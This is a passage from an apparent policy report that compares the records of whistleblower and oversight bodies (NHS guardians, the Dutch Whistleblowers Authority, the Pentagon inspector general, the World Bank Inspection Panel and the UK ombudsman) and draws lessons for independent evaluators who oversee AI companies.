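Guardians recorded signs of retaliation in 2.6% of cases, compared with the Dutch figure of 88%. These figures probably overstate the difference between English hospitals and Dutch employers, because they cover different groups. The guardians' figure includes everyone who brought a concern, even people who had only just spoken up and had not yet suffered for it, while the Dutch figure covers a few dozen people at the end of long and serious cases. Employees may also hesitate to report retaliation to a guardian their employer appointed.

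Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback, an encouraging 74.1% said they would speak up again, but there were 18,113 cases in the same period. If each response belonged to a separate case, the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on how everyone else would have answered. People who left their jobs after a bad experience would be among the hardest to survey.

The NHS's own staff survey is less encouraging. Its score for speaking up fell to a five-year low in 2025, when 61.5% of staff felt safe raising any concern but only 47.6% believed their organisation would act on it. Protecting people from retaliation removes their fear of speaking up, but not their doubt that anything will be done.

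### The closure of the National Guardian's Office

The government closed the office at the end of June 2026, as NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026) confirmed. The decision followed a review of patient safety organisations by Penny Dash, who wanted to "streamline functions relating to staff voice", according to the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). The stated purpose was to remove overlap, and the government did not claim that guardians' reports had been unreliable.

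Hospitals must still have guardians under the standard NHS contract for 2026/27. NHS England now supports them, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, is supposed to assess whether their arrangements work. But NHS England also helps to run the service that staff complain about. Experts quoted by the Health Service Journal (2026) warned that its takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. The old office was not fully independent either, since NHS England and the Care Quality Commission paid for it. But a guardian in dispute with her hospital could at least call someone outside the management structure. The office handled 184 support calls in its last year. More than a third came from guardians who wanted help with their role, often because their leaders gave them too little support or time.

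A government can thus weaken a body without changing its powers, by moving its work to an organisation with other loyalties. Slovakia's government went further and abolished its whistleblower office, according to Huis voor Klokkenluiders. It set up a replacement, which the constitutional court has blocked for now. No statute or court protects embedded evaluators at AI companies, and the company can end the arrangement when the contract expires.

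### Retaliation complaints at the Pentagon

Inspectors general are the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general also investigates complaints from employees of defence contractors who say their employer retaliated against them. It cannot reinstate anyone, but it reports its findings to the head of the agency, who can order the contractor to reinstate the employee and pay compensation. An employee who gets no such order within 210 days can sue.

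In 2013 Congress extended these protections to subcontractors' staff and to people who report misconduct to a manager responsible for dealing with it. But complainants have to give their names, because the inspector general's office says it cannot investigate anonymous complaints of retaliation (DVIDS's *‘Whistleblower Law’ Gains Momentum*). That seems unavoidable, since an investigator has to know who complained to check whether the company punished them. The investigator could still check a monitor without knowing who reported it.

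Very few of these complaints succeed. The office handled 370 in about three years from mid-2013, according to Federal News Network. It dismissed 322 for lack of evidence and complainants withdrew 22, which left 26 for formal investigation. The office upheld one. Four years later, it had upheld four in total, according to Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved*.

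The burden of proof favours the employee, as it does under SB 53, so it doesn't explain the low number. It helps only people whose complaints are investigated, and 87% of these complaints never were. Some of them were surely mistaken, but if even one in ten had been true, there would have been 37 real cases of retaliation, and the office would have confirmed one of them.

The investigations were also slow. The US Government Accountability Office (2017), in *Whistleblower Protection*, found that the office missed its deadlines in more than 83% of the civilian and contractor retaliation investigations it closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, though their average length had fallen.

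The inspector general has since encouraged people to try to settle with help from a neutral official in its office. For someone who needs money or a clean reference soon, a settlement may be better than a finding years later. It does less for her colleagues, who will probably never learn whether the employer admitted anything. The case also adds nothing to the record they use to judge their own chances.

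These bodies do still sometimes uphold complaints against employers. In one case, a contractor's employee made disclosures about a government official during a Navy investigation, and the official then told the contractor to remove the employee from the contract. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services, LLC Crane, Indiana* (2026) upheld the complaint against both the official and the contractor. An AI company could put the same pressure on a staffing agency or an evaluation firm, even if it had promised not to retaliate against its own employees.

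The Pentagon's inspector general has more people to protect than before 2013, but the job is less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears outsiders' complaints about Bank projects and checks whether the Bank followed its own policies. It is a rare case of an organisation creating a body to judge its own conduct. The Bank's board decides whether the Panel may investigate. If the Panel finds failures, the Bank's managers propose remedies and the board votes on them. The Panel can't order compensation or stop a project.

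In its first 30 years, the World Bank's Inspection Panel received fewer than 200 complaints, or about six a year, and investigated only a minority of them. A small number of cases can still matter. In 2014 and 2015, villagers in western Uganda complained about a road project whose workers had sexually abused local girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, before the Panel had finished investigating. This punished the government but didn't in itself help the girls. The Bank later set up a task force on gender-based violence. The Panel completed its report in 2016, nearly two years after the first complaint.

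For most of its history, the Panel could not routinely check whether managers had kept their promises. In 2020, after an outside review found that the Bank offered complainants fewer options than similar lenders did, the board gave the Panel a limited power to check and set up a separate service for resolving disputes by agreement. Both changes depended on the goodwill of the board, which stands above the managers. Transluce's right to take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends on the same kind of goodwill.

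Panel members are barred from ever working for the Bank again after their term, so they have no future job there to protect. AI evaluators lack this safeguard. METR and Transluce, for example, both hope to do further assessments at OpenAI.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2015 that critics of World Bank projects in Cambodia, India, Uganda and Uzbekistan had faced threats, harassment and, in some cases, criminal charges. The Bank's Inspection Panel issued guidelines on retaliation in 2016. These can reduce the danger, but the Panel has no police or courts.

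### An ombudsman whose advice governments usually take

Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman shows that an organisation may comply even when it can't be forced to. Since 1967 the ombudsman has investigated complaints that government departments treated people unfairly. It can demand documents and question witnesses much as a court can, but its recommendations aren't binding. Departments still accept nearly all of them and very rarely refuse one openly.

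If a department refuses to follow a recommendation, the ombudsman can report the refusal to Parliament, where a committee may question the minister in public. In 2005 the ombudsman criticised a scheme that compensated British civilians whom Japan had interned during the Second World War but excluded those without a parent or grandparent born in Britain. The Ministry of Defence at first refused to reconsider. A committee of MPs backed the ombudsman, the ministry found that it had applied its own rules inconsistently, and in 2006 the government extended the scheme to more internees.

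Parliament's support does not always secure an expensive remedy. In March 2024 the ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. It recommended payments of up to £2,950 each and took the matter straight to Parliament because it doubted that the department would pay. That December the government apologised for the delay but rejected compensation, which it said could cost £10.5 billion.

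An AI evaluator can copy only part of this arrangement. It can publicize a company's refusal, as METR can when it disputes a redaction, but no committee will automatically summon the company's chief executive. A legislature could provide that support without giving the evaluator the power to impose sanctions, for example by holding a hearing whenever a large developer rejected a safety finding. The ombudsman's right to see documents would be harder to replace. MPs can confidently back the ombudsman because it has read the department's files, but Apollo may have to tell lawmakers that OpenAI did not show it enough to reach a conclusion.

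### Whether many reports mean trust or trouble

Company hotlines offer far more data than any of these bodies, though hotline reports go to the companies themselves. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports by employees of US public companies from NAVEX, the firm whose system Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they compared how heavily companies used their hotlines with the lawsuits and government fines that followed. They allowed for differences such as size and industry, because a company with more employees naturally has more reports and more lawsuits.

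Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and fines, and paid smaller amounts. In an earlier summary of the research for *Harvard Business Review*, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. That increase is roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth.

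A company with more reports can have fewer problems. Suppose one company has 200 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 100 problems and its staff report 40%. The first company receives 20 reports and has 180 unreported problems, while the second receives 40 reports and has 60 unreported problems. Someone who saw only the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the second company had more problems.

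The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage staff to speak and avoid breaking the law, in which case a hotline would do little for a company with bad managers. The study also covered only companies that had chosen to buy a hotline from the same firm. Its outcomes were lawsuits and fines, which are a poor measure of AI hazards because a dangerous training run may break no law and harm nobody for years.

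The NHS figures show that the number of cases alone does not measure trust. Guardians were receiving nearly twice as many cases in 2025 as in 2021/22, and the National Guardian's Office said its 38,158 cases demonstrated "increased confidence in the system". Yet staff had less confidence in speaking up in 2025 than in any of the previous four years. More organisations had guardians by then, and staff under greater pressure may have had more to complain about. To interpret the number of reports to its hotline, an AI company would need a separate survey asking staff whether they had seen a problem and whether they had reported it.

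### The four records side by side

The figures below are not a sound basis for ranking the four bodies, because "upheld" means something different in each row and the retaliation figures come from groups of people at different stages of a case.

| Body | Volume | Time taken | Upheld | Recommendations followed | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Whistleblowers Authority | 697 requests for advice and 93 for investigation in 2025 | Up to six weeks' wait for advice; investigations often exceed a year | None of 43 assessments led to an investigation; the one investigation completed found a breach | No rate published | 88% of 41 closed whistleblower cases |
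| NHS guardians | 38,158 cases in 2024/25 | No figure published | Guardians do not rule on cases | No rate published | Signs of it in 2.6% of 18,113 cases |
| Pentagon inspector general (contractors) | About 120 complaints a year from mid-2013 | Missed deadlines in over 83% of civilian and contractor investigations | 1 of 370 complaints | The agency head decides | Every complaint alleges it |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | About six complaints a year | Nearly two years in the Ugandan case | It rules on the Bank's compliance, not on each complaint | The board votes on remedies; limited checks since 2020 | No rate published |

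The most obvious gap is in the column on recommendations. Any of these bodies could ask recipients after a year what they did about its advice and publish the answers, as NASA has done with its aviation alerts. Those answers would be the best evidence of usefulness available to a body that can only recommend.

### What the next reporter learns from the record

Long queues and few successes may not deter people who have no alternative. Requests for investigation to the Dutch Authority more than tripled in 2025, even though it had a history of backlogs and had completed two investigations the year before. The Authority says that many people come to it as a last resort. Probably few of them have read its annual report.

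A researcher at an AI company, by contrast, can see a lawyer, go to the Attorney General or resign and speak publicly. She also works in a small field, so if an evaluator took four months to answer one colleague and never confirmed another's report, she would probably hear about both. The handful of cases at each laboratory could therefore affect an evaluator's reputation more than hundreds of cases affect a national authority's.

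Delay can put off people who have already made contact. Dutch advisers lost touch with the person in 18% of the cases they closed, despite several attempts to reach them. The Authority doesn't know why, and some may have solved their problem. Others were angry about the wait, although the Authority says their anger usually faded once an adviser took them seriously. An AI evaluator with a backlog could at least reply within a day or two and say honestly when it will look at the report, so that the researcher can go elsewhere if the training run will finish before then.

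A low substantiation rate discourages people most when they can't see the reasons for it. If a body dismisses nine complaints in ten, the next reporter may conclude that it doesn't believe people like her. She would interpret the figure differently if she knew that most of the nine were about pay. The Dutch Authority publishes such reasons for its advice cases, and they show that many people had contacted the wrong body. Federal News Network reported that most of the Pentagon's dismissals were for lack of evidence. That reason is less informative, because the complaint could have been false, or true but impossible for the investigator to prove.

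The problem of ignored findings is harder to dismiss. More NHS staff doubt that managers will act than feel unsafe speaking up, and they may be right whatever their guardian does. A guardian or evaluator can tell the reporter exactly what it asked the company to change and how the company replied. This won't make the company act, but it lets her know whether the company refused or the recipient of her report gave up.

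Visible retaliation probably has the strongest effect on people who are easy to replace. In a survey for the National Guardian's Office, 60.4% of temporary NHS workers felt they had no voice, and many feared losing future shifts if they raised a concern. A hospital can stop offering shifts to a temporary nurse who complains, without dismissing her. Contractors at AI laboratories face the same risk, and an evaluator that counts only dismissals would miss it.
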